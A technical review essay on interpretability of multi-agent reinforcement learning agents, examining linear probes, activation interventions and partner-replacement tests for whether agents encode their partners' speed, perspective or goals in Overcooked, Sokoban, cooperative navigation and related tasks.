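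In training, both of a partner's cooldowns come from the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9}, and in the tests they come from {0, 2, 3, 8, 10}. Both sets contain 2 and 3, so four of the 25 possible test pairs, (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 3), can also occur in training. Mon-Williams and colleagues describe 24 test partners as not encountered during training, but any 24 of the 25 pairs include at least three of those four. Most of the test partners are still strictly unseen, although they all run the same two subtask networks and differ only in speed.

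### How memory can track a partner's speed

The learning agent's network contains a gated recurrent unit, a layer of 128 numbers that persists from one step to the next. At each step the layer mixes its old contents with new ones:

$$h_t = (1 - g_t) \odot h_{t-1} + g_t \odot \tilde{h}_t.$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, and $\tilde{h}_t$ is a candidate state that the network computes from the new observation and $h_{t-1}$. The gate $g_t$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each unit, and $\odot$ means multiplication unit by unit. The closer a unit's gate is to 1, the more the candidate replaces the unit's old value.

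A single unit of this kind could measure speed. Suppose its gate stays at 0.05, and its candidate is 1 whenever the partner has just moved and 0 otherwise. The network can detect a move by comparing the partner's position with the one in memory. The unit then settles near the share of recent steps on which the partner moved. If a cooldown of 3 means three idle steps between moves, that share is 0.25, and for a cooldown of 9 it is 0.1. The unit starts the episode at zero and gets halfway to its final value in about 14 steps, so the estimate improves as the episode goes on. The trained networks may work quite differently.

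### Three ways of training the same network

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared agents that trained with diverse partners and could direct them, agents that trained with diverse partners but could not direct them, and agents that trained with only one partner. They ran the agents 20 times with each of 46 partners in each of five kitchen layouts and recorded the agents' hidden states. Linear probes predicted the partner's speed at one subtask from the average hidden state up to a given time step.

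| Partners in training | Control over the partner's subtask | Information about partner speed in the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Yes | Most |
| One | Yes | Less |
| Many | No | Least |

At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline that received random numbers instead of hidden states. Their accuracy then rose in all three groups, as expected if the networks accumulate evidence about their partner during the episode.

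The agents' play fits the probe results. With new partners, the recurrent agents that had trained with diverse partners scored higher than both the single-partner agents and agents without memory. Their partners also spent more of their time on the subtask they were faster at.

Probe accuracy rose among the single-partner agents, even though they had only ever met one partner and training gave them no reason to distinguish between partners. Any recurrent network retains traces of what it has observed, and a kitchen with a fast partner fills with soup sooner than one with a slow partner. The random-number baseline cannot measure how much these traces contribute to probe accuracy, for the same reason that noise could not in the Tartu preprint. The single-partner agents are a better baseline, and only accuracy above theirs is good evidence that diverse training had an effect.

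Some details of the procedure weaken the comparison. The probes were trained on 16 of the 20 runs with each partner and tested on the other four, so every partner appeared in both sets. A good score means that the probe works for new starting positions, but it could still fail with a new combination of speeds. The test cooldowns also allow only 25 pairs, so they can't account for all 46 partners. For each layout, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained agents with five random seeds and kept the one with the highest reward. If encoding the partner increases reward, this selection favours networks that do it, mainly in the group where the encoding is useful.

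Agents that had met many partners but could not direct them encoded less about partner speed than agents that had met only one (bottom of the table). Mon-Williams and colleagues call this striking and attribute it to the lack of control. But the two groups differ in both number of partners and control, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either. A fourth group, with one partner and no control, would complete the design.

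The agents without control may also have encoded less simply because they had less to observe. An agent that directs its partner can watch it do both subtasks at any time. For the agents without control, the partner apparently switched subtasks only once, halfway through, so before the switch they could not observe how fast it would be at the other subtask. A researcher could check this by feeding identical recorded episodes to the networks from all the groups. Any remaining difference would then lie in what the networks retain.

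### When knowing the partner changes the best action

The results make sense if a network encodes its partner to the extent that doing so pays. Decision theory has a measure for this, the value of information. Let $k$ be the kind of partner, $a$ a plan for dividing the work, and $R(a, k)$ the expected number of soups. The value of knowing the partner is

$$\mathbb{E}_k\left[\max_a R(a, k)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_k\left[R(a, k)\right].$$

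The left-hand term is the average result of an agent that chooses the best plan for each partner. The right-hand term is the result of the best single plan for all of them.

Suppose that half of an agent's partners are good with ingredients and half are good at serving, and that a team delivers 10 soups when the partner has the right job and 4 when it has the wrong one (the numbers are invented). An agent that recognises its partner averages 10 soups and an agent that doesn't averages 7, so the information is worth 3 soups. With a single partner in training, the two averages are equal and the information is worth nothing. It is also worth nothing if one plan is best for every partner, however much the partners differ.

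While choosing settings for the experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues found that when they made the learning agent faster than a cooldown of 2, it converged to a policy that did not depend on the partner's properties. An agent that can do most of the cooking itself gains little from assessing its partner. They did not run a separate probe analysis for this case, but it supports their account more directly than the group without control does.

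Information has less value when an agent loses control, but it may still have some, because the agent can adjust its own work to its partner's. The formula also predicts no difference between having one partner and having a useless choice among many, so it doesn't explain the order of the two weaker groups.

In cooperative navigation, the value of information is close to zero when every partner keeps to its own landmark. It rises when the agents can't rely on fixed habits, as was the case for the reordered agents in the main Tartu probe result. The reordering removed a confound from the probes and, on this account, also made it useful for the networks to compute where their partners were going.

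### A new partner in the middle of an episode

An agent's hidden state might encode the partner at the start of an episode and never update that representation. To test for this, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained another set of agents in episodes of 600 steps. In half of these episodes, the partner's speeds changed once, at a random moment between 30 and 70 per cent of the way through. In the tests, the change always came at step 300 and reversed the profile, so a partner that had been fast with ingredients and slow at serving became slow with ingredients and fast at serving.

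In all three layouts tested, the rate of soup production rose again after the change. The agents mostly assigned their partners to ingredients before step 300 and to serving afterwards. Before the change, the hidden states on a two-dimensional map lay roughly where they lie in episodes with a constant partner who is fast with ingredients. Afterwards, they moved to the region for the opposite partner.

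This is stronger evidence than the probes give, because the hidden state and the division of work change together when the partner changes, while the kitchen, the network and the episode stay the same. But the agents had practised such changes, so the experiment shows how they follow a familiar kind of change and shows little about how they respond to an unexpected one. The researchers also did not alter the hidden state directly. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose, as future work, starting an agent with the final hidden state from an earlier episode to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner.

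These agents encode a partner's speed rather than its goal. Speed normally stays constant for hundreds of steps, so a slow running average is enough to estimate it. In cooperative navigation, a partner may change its destination within a 25-step episode when it finds a landmark taken, and an average over the past would then point to the wrong place. The Overcooked agents don't need to infer what their partner is trying to do, because they set its subtask themselves. All the evidence comes from one game, although Mon-Williams and colleagues expect the findings to generalise.

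### Agents that cannot see their partner

In another experiment, the learning agent received only its own position, its orientation and the object in its hands. It could not see the partner or the rest of the kitchen. The partner always worked on the ingredients, and its competence depended on how often it took random actions. The test partners did so 0, 5, 10, 90, 95 or 100 per cent of the time.

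| Agent | Average soups per episode |
|---|---|
| Recurrent, diverse partners | 9.43 |
| Recurrent, one partner | 5.8 |
| Without memory | 1.08 |

Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner modelling emerges even in these "blind" agents. Their evidence is behavioural, based on the number of soups made, with no probe results. The low score without memory is weak evidence about partner modelling, because an agent that sees only its own tile and can't remember what it has done will struggle to cook with anyone.

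The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more informative, since both agents have memory. It fits with the agent inferring its partner's competence from what it finds, for instance from whether there is soup to collect when it reaches the pot. The test partners were either nearly perfect or nearly useless, so the agent would only need to tell good partners from bad ones. An agent could also have learned a routine that tolerates failure, such as adding ingredients whenever the soup isn't ready, without encoding anything lasting about its partner. Probes on these hidden states could help distinguish the two explanations.

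The experiment also complicates the claim about influence. Diverse training helped even though the partner had only one job, which left the agent no subtask to assign. The agent could change only its own share of the work. This case fits the broader condition, that knowing the partner changes which action is best, better than it fits the condition that the agent can control the partner.

### What another agent can see

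In an earlier experiment from the Tartu group, an agent's reward depended mainly on whether another agent could see a piece of food. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) adapted a study in which a low-ranking chimpanzee got more food when a dominant one could not see the food. The learning agent moves around a grid that contains a piece of food and a dominant agent, which doesn't learn. The learning agent receives 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant agent's field of view and loses 1,000 for eating food inside it. It also loses 0.1 points for each step.

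Labash and colleagues trained four types of agent, which received positions and chose movements either relative to themselves or relative to fixed compass directions. All four had a recurrent layer, because the food and the dominant agent can drop out of view as the agent turns. The best type used its own viewpoint for both vision and movement. It ate the food in 93.38 per cent of cases where eating was safe and avoided it in 99.3 per cent of cases where eating was unsafe.

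Linear probes on the layers of three of the four types could reliably predict whether the dominant agent saw the food. Accuracy increased through the network, peaked around the last convolutional layer and the recurrent layer, and fell slightly near the output. The comparison with the raw input has the same weakness as in cooperative navigation, because what an agent sees depends on the combination of its position and orientation. But the best agent's behaviour shows that it computed and used this information, because an agent can't choose correctly in both kinds of case unless its actions depend on what the dominant agent sees.

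In the same study, Labash and colleagues also found that an input can make the answer easier to compute without helping an agent learn the task. When they trained networks only to classify the starting layout, those given fixed coordinates passed 90 per cent accuracy after four rounds of training, while those given the agent's own viewpoint reached about 83 per cent after twenty. In reinforcement learning, however, the agents with fixed coordinates did much worse. Reinforcement learning agents also had to turn the answer into movements, which was harder from a fixed map.

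The dominant agent in this task has only a position and a line of sight, and no plan for the other agent to predict. Labash and colleagues give the skill the modest label "level 0" perspective taking because their agents practised the same task for thousands of episodes, whereas children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training on them.

### Facts about team-mates in Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) was the first large probing study of agents in teams. The researchers trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to carry off each other's flag. The agents received only the pixels of their own view and the game's points, and the maps changed from game to game. Each game's four players came from this population,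 so an agent's team-mates kept changing.

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had recently seen its team-mate. They asked each question at five points, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 targets. They then trained linear probes on the agents' recurrent hidden states from 4.5 million game situations. They also probed an untrained network with random weights, a control that the Tartu studies lack.

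During training, probes could first predict facts about the agent's own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about the team-mate's situation. Networks may first encode whatever brings reward soonest, which would explain this order, but facts about a team-mate may also be harder to extract from pixels.

One unit came to be active if and only if the agent's team-mate was holding the flag. After about 45,000 games, this information was spread over many units, and by about 200,000 games a single unit carried it. It may have been easy to infer, since players can see the flag's status on their screens. In a team of two, if an agent knows its team has the flag and isn't carrying it, it can conclude that its team-mate is.

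Probes on the population-trained agent detected when both flags lay dropped away from their bases with a score of 91 per cent, against 70 per cent for an agent that trained only with copies of itself. (The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 50 per cent is chance.) The agents also differed in their memory and internal rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied team-mates on these representations.

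### When reward is not enough

Later work extends probing to other tasks. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses linear probes on driving policies to predict the agent's own plan and the surrounding vehicles. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of recurrent agents to coordinate within a short time window. The agents learned to wait when their partner was far away, and information about the partner became stronger in their networks. Disrupting units that encoded the decisions to "hold" or "proceed" impaired cooperation. But those units encode the agent's own decision, so this doesn't show that the agent relies on a separate representation of its partner.

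Agents may not always learn useful information about others. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that training on reward alone may neglect information about team-mates because it may not directly influence the agent's reward. It proposes also training the hidden state to predict the team-mates' future movements and rewards.

*SkyNet* (2026) tested such extra training targets in a card game where players hold face-down cards. It used linear probes to predict the total value of the opponents' hidden cards, with data from 44,179 decisions in 150 games. On the baseline agent, which was trained on reward alone, the probes did no better than always guessing the average, even though opponents' cards matter in the game. On the best agent with additional prediction targets, they explained 16.8 per cent of the variance. Hidden cards are hard to infer from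 play, so even a good player might not predict them much better, and a linear probe could miss what a network encodes in another form.

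## Altering hidden states to see whether behaviour changes

A probe's score does not depend on how the agent turns its activations into actions, so a probe can decode information that does not influence what the agent does.

A layer of two units is enough to show this. Let $h = (h_1, h_2)$ be the activations, and let the agent's push to the right be $u \cdot h$ with weights $u = (0, 1)$. Suppose $h_1$ is 1 whenever the partner is heading for landmark 1 and −1 otherwise. A probe with weights $v = (1, 0)$ identifies these cases perfectly, but the push depends only on $h_2$. Adding $\alpha$ times the probe's weights to the activations changes the push by

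$$u \cdot (h + \alpha v) - u \cdot h = \alpha\, u \cdot v,$$

which is zero here, however large $\alpha$ is.

Carried out while the agent is acting, the same operation is the causal test that Barez and colleagues recommend. If the agent uses the information, its behaviour should change to match the probe's new answer. The other option is to remove the direction. If $v$ has length 1, then

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

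leaves the probe with nothing to go on, since $v \cdot h' = 0$. An agent that depended on the information along $v$ should now do worse. Both versions need a comparison with a random direction, because any change can put the network into states that never occurred in training, and behaviour may suffer for that reason alone.

When a researcher alters an agent's representation of a partner's goal, the predicted change in behaviour depends on the situation. Suppose agent 1 in cooperative navigation is heading for landmark 2, and the researcher adds the direction for "agent 3 will end up on landmark 2" to agent 1's first hidden layer. If agent 1 uses this information, it should turn to another landmark more often than it does after a random change. Adding the direction for "agent 3 will end up on landmark 3" should have little effect, because landmark 2 stays free. An average over all situations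 would mix the two cases and understate the effect. Neither Tartu paper includes such a test, so their probe results show only that the information can be decoded. The same is true of the partner speeds that Mon-Williams and colleagues decoded.

### Steering a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues showed in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the method works well on a single agent in Sokoban. The agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps.

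The network has three recurrent layers. Each stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move, so a probe can examine one square at a time. Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Both have five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. A probe for one square therefore needs only 160 weights, 32 for each answer. When the answers are drawn over the whole board, they usually form connected paths for the agent and routes from boxes to targets.

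Probes on the memory did far better than probes on the raw observation. As in the Tartu study, this comparison is rather easy to win, because the observation of a single square gives only what is on it now. The intervention is the stronger evidence. If $g_{x,y}$ stands for the 32 numbers at square $(x, y)$ and $w_k$ for the probe's weights for answer $k$, the intervention is

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

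This raises the probe's score for answer $k$ by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$, so a change in the probe's answer would be unsurprising. An experiment is needed to find out whether the agent's route also changes.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent takes without intervention, and a long one. In one set of levels, these are routes for the agent to reach the boxes, and in the other, they are routes for one box to reach its target. To steer the agent onto the long route, they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step, and a direction vector to the square where the long route begins. They stopped adding the direction vector once the agent had made the corresponding move. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors from probes with random weights, scaled to a similar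 length. Each figure in the table is an average over five probes, with 200 levels of each type.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes outperform random vectors in every case, most clearly in layer 3 and least clearly for box paths in layer 1. But random vectors still sent the agent down the intended path in about 30 per cent of cases, which is high for vectors that represent nothing. This is probably because the levels offer only two routes and the intervention disturbs the hidden state at the squares of the short one at every step. A random vector can therefore lead the agent to take the long route just by disrupting the short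 one.

The random probes' success rates also differed greatly from one another. For the agent's path, their standard deviations were between 33 and 38 percentage points, compared with at most 1.9 for the trained probes. With five probes and averages near 30 per cent, a spread this wide means that at least one random probe in each layer succeeded in more than half of the levels. Researchers who used a single random vector could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion in either direction.

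Bush and colleagues have further evidence that is harder to attribute to disturbance. They used the same vectors to encourage correct play in levels that the agent normally fails to solve, and report that the results again fit a causal role for the plans. An accidental disturbance is much more likely to make an agent leave a good route than find one. They also followed the agent through the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could predict its future moves, the more additional levels it solved when forced to stand still for five steps before acting. This would be expected if the agent uses the extra time to improve its plan, but both measures could also rise simply because training improves the network.

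Sokoban has only one agent, so all of these plans are the agent's own. This makes the test easier than it would be for a partner's goal. A plan to step left from a certain square leads directly to that action, whereas information about where a partner is going may call for a different action or none at all.

### An attempt on a partner's goal

Cao (2026), in *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, tried the same procedure on a partner's goal. This personal research post describes a small experiment and should carry less weight than the published studies, but it addresses the question directly.

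Two agents start at the bottom of a nine-by-seven grid and head for goals at the top, which they reach through a left, centre or right corridor. Each agent receives a private goal at the start of each episode, so agent A has to infer agent B's goal from B's movements. If both enter a bottleneck at the same time, they collide and incur a penalty. Their network is a modified version of the Sokoban one, with a memory of 32 numbers for each of the 63 squares, or 2,016 in all.

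Cao trained probes to predict B's corridor from A's memory. Their macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights the three corridors equally, was 0.344 at step 0, about the level of guessing. It reached 0.903 by step 5.

The low starting score shows that A's network had no information about B's goal before B moved. It also bears on the exclusion problem. If the two goals always differed, a probe that could read A's own goal would score about 0.5 from the start, so either the goals can coincide or the probe could not yet read A's own goal from the memory. The rise in the score is harder to interpret. On a grid this small, B may be in or near its corridor after five moves, so a memory that contained only B's current position would also allow a high score.

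For the intervention, Cao took the probe's weights for one corridor, scaled them to match the size of A's memory, and added them during a live episode. A's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but A carried on much as before. He measured the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of each action $a$ in the two conditions. This is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so a positive value shows only that something changed. The comparison with a random vector is more informative, and here only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect, by a factor of 1.35.

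Even that result is weak. If the three corridor vectors were no better than random, each of the four vectors would be equally likely to have the largest effect, so at least one corridor vector would have a larger effect than the random one three times out of four. The wide spread among random probes in Sokoban is another reason not to rely on a single random vector.

Cao's preferred explanation for the failure is that logistic regression finds the direction that best predicts B's corridor, while the policy may respond to a different direction. Suppose that both units in the two-unit example now carry the partner's goal, $h_1$ with little noise and $h_2$ with more. A probe will put most of its weight on $h_1$, but the push still depends on $h_2$. Adding to $h_1$ then changes nothing, even though the agent does use information about its partner. A failed injection is therefore weaker evidence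 than a successful one.

Two directions in a large memory can be nearly perpendicular by chance. The typical cosine of the angle between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.02 for 2,016 dimensions. Cao adds that the network may spread a partner's goal over many dimensions, and that the choice of a corridor is less directly tied to the next action than the single moves probed in Sokoban. He did not test this explanation, but one could test it by calculating how A's action probabilities change with each number in its memory. This gives the direction that most affects the policy at that moment, which could then be compared with the probe's direction.

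The design of the task suggests two other explanations. First, A's destination is fixed in advance, so a false belief about B can change A's route or timing but gives it no reason to go to a different goal. Even a change of timing makes sense only if the false belief places B in A's way, so Cao might have found a larger effect if he had looked only at moments when the injected corridor conflicted with A's own route. Second, the false belief may have been short-lived. A's network updates its memory from what it observes, and at the next step it could again observe B moving towards its real goal. Bush and colleagues avoided this by repeating part of their intervention at every step. Cao reports the shift in action probabilities at the moment of injection and does not describe repeating the injection.

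Cao also warns that his two agents shared one set of weights, which he calls a massive confound because the decodable goal might be an artefact of the shared parameters instead of an inference from observation. He is partly right, because sharing weights makes B an unusually familiar partner. A interprets B's movements with the same network that produced them, so the weights that turn A's own goal into movement might also help to relate B's movement to a goal. Success with such a partner would reveal little about partners with other habits. However, shared weights do not by themselves give A access to B's private goal, since each agent computes its own activations from its own input, and the chance-level score at step 0 is evidence against a leak.

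He then moved to Overcooked, using networks that other researchers had trained. Their recurrent layer holds a single list of 64 numbers instead of a map of the board. Injecting the direction for a dish lowered the team's score by 20 points, but he could not tell whether the agent now acted as if it held a dish, as if its partner held one, or as if a dish lay somewhere in the kitchen. He reports no random control for this test, so the score may have dropped simply because the injection disturbed the network.

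### Removing the activity that two networks share

Another approach starts from the activations of both agents and needs no goal labels. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of mice and pairs of artificial agents. They performed an operation on the artificial agents that is not yet practical in a living brain.

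The artificial agents are a chaser and an explorer on a ten-by-ten grid. The explorer earns reward for visiting new tiles, and the chaser for colliding with the explorer. Each agent sees only a seven-by-seven area and has its own recurrent network of 256 units, with no shared weights. The researchers trained ten pairs. As a control, they trained agents that received no reward for collisions and could not see their partner.

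To find what two networks have in common, they recorded both during the same episodes. Let $X$ hold the chaser's activations, with one row per unit and one column per time step, and let $Y$ hold the explorer's. Each row has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant factor, the covariance between the two networks is the matrix

$$C = XY^{\top} = W_X\, \Delta\, W_Y^{\top}.$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of $C$ is large if unit $i$ of the chaser and unit $j$ of the explorer tend to rise and fall together. The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of $C$. The first columns of $W_X$ and $W_Y$ contain the weights for one sum of activations per agent, chosen to maximise the covariance between the two sums. Each later pair of columns does the same using only directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. The diagonal entries of $\Delta$ measure how strongly each pair of sums covaries, in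 descending order.

Any two long recordings will covary somewhat by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore shifted one recording in time relative to the other by a random amount, repeated this 10,000 times, and counted a dimension as shared only if it exceeded 97.5 per cent of the shifted versions in both covariance and correlation. Chasers and explorers had significantly more shared dimensions than the control pairs. Control agents still had almost no shared dimensions when they were given a view of each other, so seeing the same things is not enough to produce the effect.

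The researchers then removed the chaser's ten strongest shared dimensions. If the columns of $P$ are these ten directions, the network chose its action from

$$h' = (I - PP^{\top})\,h$$

instead of from $h$. The chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed further away from it on average. All three changes were statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues call the reduction in social actions substantial, but show its size in plots without stating percentages. Removing a similar amount of variance, in the form of 25 random components outside the ten shared dimensions, caused no significant drop.

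This shows that the policy uses the shared dimensions, which probes alone could not show. The chaser's action scores are a weighted sum of its activations, $Wh + b$, so removing the ten directions changes the scores by $-WPP^{\top}h$. This change can be nonzero only if the weights $W$ for those directions are nonzero.

It is less clear what the shared dimensions represent. A chaser following an explorer soon moves in much the same direction, so activity related to the chaser's own movement will covary with activity in the explorer's network. Removing this activity would make the chaser steer badly and therefore do worse on all three measures. The random components are a weak control for this because they match the shared dimensions in variance but not necessarily in influence on the action. A stricter control would remove dimensions outside the shared set that affect the action equally strongly.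 Measuring how well the damaged chaser still explores new tiles would also help separate a social deficit from a general one.

Zhang and colleagues have evidence that the shared dimensions seem to mix information about the chaser and its partner, the explorer. After they controlled for the chaser's own behaviour, the explorer's behaviour still explained some of the variance in the chaser's network, and it explained more in the top shared dimension. Chasers whose action-related activity contained more information about the explorer also had more collisions.

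However, a shared dimension need not represent a goal. If each network has a unit that becomes active when the two agents are close together, the two units will covary strongly, but neither will encode where the other agent will go next. The method would also miss some goal representations. A scripted partner has no network, so there is no matrix $Y$ and no shared dimension to find, but the learning agent could still represent where the partner is going. The explorer also isn't a good subject for research on goals, because it looks for new tiles throughout the episode instead of choosing between a few fixed destinations, as the agents in cooperative navigation do.

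### Units for waiting and going ahead

Jiang and colleagues, from the same laboratory, ran a companion study of cooperation. Their result is more specific because they selected units by their relation to both agents' positions. Two artificial agents each occupy one side of a divided arena. To earn a reward, both must reach a "nose poke" location within two time steps of each other and then collect "water". The locations vary from trial to trial, so the agents can't succeed by learning a fixed rhythm.

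Jiang and colleagues first tested whether the agents need to see each other. When they removed the partner's location from a trained agent's input, the number of successful trials fell substantially. The same change had no effect on agents that had learned to earn rewards independently. Agents trained from the start without seeing their partner learned to drink but not to cooperate. The cooperative policy therefore depends on the partner's position, although this test does not show where in the network this information is held.

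Jiang and colleagues looked for two kinds of unit. "Proceed" units are more active when both agents are approaching their poke locations. "Hold" units track the difference between the two agents' distances to those locations, and are more active when the agent is close and its partner is still far away. The researchers removed units of each kind and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random units.

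| Units removed | Total pokes | Successful trials | Pokes without the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 73% fewer | Fewer | No increase |
| Hold | Little change | Fewer | More |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Removing random units had little effect, even when the researchers removed more of them to match the variance of the selected units. An agent without hold units poked about as often as before but at the wrong times, while an agent without proceed units mostly failed to poke at all. These different errors are better evidence than the overall loss of reward, since general damage would not be expected to produce them.

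The increase in mistimed pokes is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that an agent uses internal information about its partner. But a hold unit encodes the agent's own decision and does not need to predict the partner's goal. Both agents always have the same goal, to poke and then drink, so only the partner's timing varies, and the agent can judge that from the partner's current distance to the poke location.

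## Replacing the training partners with fixed-goal agents

Changing an agent's partners without changing its network is another way to test whether it takes them into account. The Tartu group did this with agents trained using unmodified MADDPG. They kept one trained agent, replaced its two co-trained partners with scripted agents, and measured how often the new team still covered all three landmarks.

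### Landmark preferences among co-trained agents

Matiisen and colleagues first counted how often each agent ended up at each landmark when playing with its usual partners. In the training run they present in detail, the agents covered all three landmarks, one each, in 48 per cent of episodes. The table ranks each agent's landmarks by how often the agent covered them in those successful episodes.

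| | Most often | Second | Least often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | landmark 1 (74%) | landmark 2 (25%) | landmark 3 (1%) |
| Agent 2 | landmark 2 (75%) | landmark 1 (25%) | landmark 3 (0%) |
| Agent 3 | landmark 3 (99%) | landmark 1 (1%) | landmark 2 (0%) |

The two zeros rule out every assignment that puts agent 2 on landmark 3 or agent 3 on landmark 2. Three of the six possible assignments remain, so we can work out how often the team used each one. Allowing for rounding, each agent covered the landmark with its own number in 74 per cent of the successful episodes, agents 1 and 2 swapped in 25 per cent, and agents 1 and 3 swapped in 1 per cent. Agent 3 therefore almost always covered landmark 3, while agents 1 and 2 divided the other two landmarks in either of two ways.

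The pattern was similar in all five training runs. The reward does not favour any assignment, so the preferences must have arisen during training.

### Two reserved landmarks and a free one

A fixed-goal agent is a scripted partner that always goes straight to one given landmark. Matiisen and colleagues call it a "Sheldon" agent, after the character in *The Big Bang Theory* who insists on his own spot on the couch. In each test, two fixed-goal agents took two landmarks and the trained agent had to cover the third. Three trained agents and three possible free landmarks make nine combinations, and the researchers ran 4,000 episodes of each. The table gives the success rate (the share of episodes in which the team covered all three landmarks) for the same training run as before.

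| | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

The nine results average 33 per cent but range from 2 to 78 per cent. When the free landmark was the agent's favourite, the team succeeded in 65, 75 and 78 per cent of episodes, or 73 per cent on average. The other six combinations average 14 per cent. Among these, agents 1 and 2 managed 42 and 28 per cent on the landmarks that they had sometimes taken from each other when playing with their usual partners. In the remaining four combinations, the success rate was between 2 and 5 per cent.

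Each agent did better with the fixed-goal agents when its favourite landmark was free than the 48 per cent it achieved with its co-trained partners. Matiisen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed-goal agents being very reliable partners, and a rough calculation supports their explanation. If each of three co-trained agents did its part with probability $p$, independently of the others, the team would succeed with probability $p^3$. Setting $p^3 = 0.48$ gives $p \approx 0.78$. With two partners that never fail, the team's success rate would be $p$, or 78 per cent. This is close to the results for the favourite landmarks, so the trained agent need not have played any better than before.

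By the same calculation, an agent that could take any free landmark as well as it takes its favourite would average over 70 per cent with such partners. The co-trained team's 48 per cent is therefore a lenient standard for the other combinations. The average of 33 per cent is 15 points below the co-trained team, but about 40 points below what such an agent would achieve.

Over all five training runs, the success rate was 55.2 per cent with co-trained partners (standard deviation 9.8 points) and 31.0 per cent with fixed-goal partners (standard deviation 29.9 points). The standard deviation with fixed-goal partners is so large because each run produced a few high scores on favourites and many low scores on the rest.

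### How much did the agents respond to their partners?

The success rates can also be compared with those of an agent that ignores its partners completely. From a given starting layout, such an agent would head for the same landmark in all three tests, whichever landmark was free. It could therefore succeed in at most one of them, and its three success rates could add up to no more than 100 per cent. An agent that always found the free landmark and always reached it would have a total of 300 per cent. (Neither Tartu paper makes this comparison.)

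Agent 3's rates add up to 85 per cent, a total it could have reached without seeing its partners. Agent 1's rates add up to 110 per cent and agent 2's to 105. With 4,000 episodes per combination, the standard error of such a total is about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain either excess over 100. Layouts in which two landmarks nearly coincide could raise the totals a little, because one agent may then cover both, and a collision can push an agent somewhere it was not heading. Agent 1 probably responded to which landmarks were taken, but the evidence that agent 2 did is weaker.

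A set of trained agents that all ignored their partners could average at most one third. Unmodified MADDPG averaged 31.0 per cent over five runs, which is no better than such agents could do, although individual agents evidently paid some attention to their partners.

### Collisions and distance

Replacing the partners also made the movements worse. The average distance from a landmark to its nearest agent rose from 0.221 to 0.299. This average covers all three landmarks, two of which had a dedicated agent. If the average distance for those two did not increase, the average distance for the free landmark rose by at least 0.23 units.

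Collisions rose from 0.50 to 6.29. Matiisen and colleagues describe these figures as averages over episodes and time steps, but 6.29 seems too high for an average per time step. Three agents form only three pairs, so even counting each collision once for each agent involved would give at most six per time step. The figures seem more likely to be averages per episode. If both use the same unit, the increase is still more than twelvefold.

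Some of the collisions occur because an agent that heads for an occupied landmark keeps running into the agent already there. Others may result from how the scripted agents move. They go straight to their landmarks, and nothing in their description suggests that they give way, whereas co-trained agents have had 100,000 episodes to learn to pass one another. Agents trained in random order have weaker landmark preferences, but their collisions also rose, from 0.49 with their own partners to 4.93 with the scripted agents, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to those preferences. The success rate is a better measure of whether an agent can take the free landmark, because it depends only on where the agents end up.

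### Do nine combinations cover every reasonable partner?

With ordinary agents as partners, any agent could be responsible when the team fails. Fixed-goal partners always do their part, so the trained agent is responsible, except in the few layouts where the landmarks are too close together for separate agents to cover them. Matiisen and colleagues give being able to tell which agent failed as a reason for the design, along with simplicity and reproducibility.

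They also argue that the design is not limiting, because testing each agent with every pair of reserved landmarks is equivalent to having two partners pick two landmarks at random, and so covers practically all reasonable partner behaviour.

This is nearly right as a list of final positions, but it leaves out which partner takes which landmark. If landmark 1 is free for agent 1, agent 2's replacement can go to landmark 2 and agent 3's to landmark 3, or the other way round. The first arrangement occurred in most of agent 1's successful episodes, and the second occurred in none of them. The difference could matter to a network whose input always lists its two partners in the same order. Counting both arrangements gives 18 combinations instead of nine, and neither paper states which arrangement it used or whether it alternated between them.

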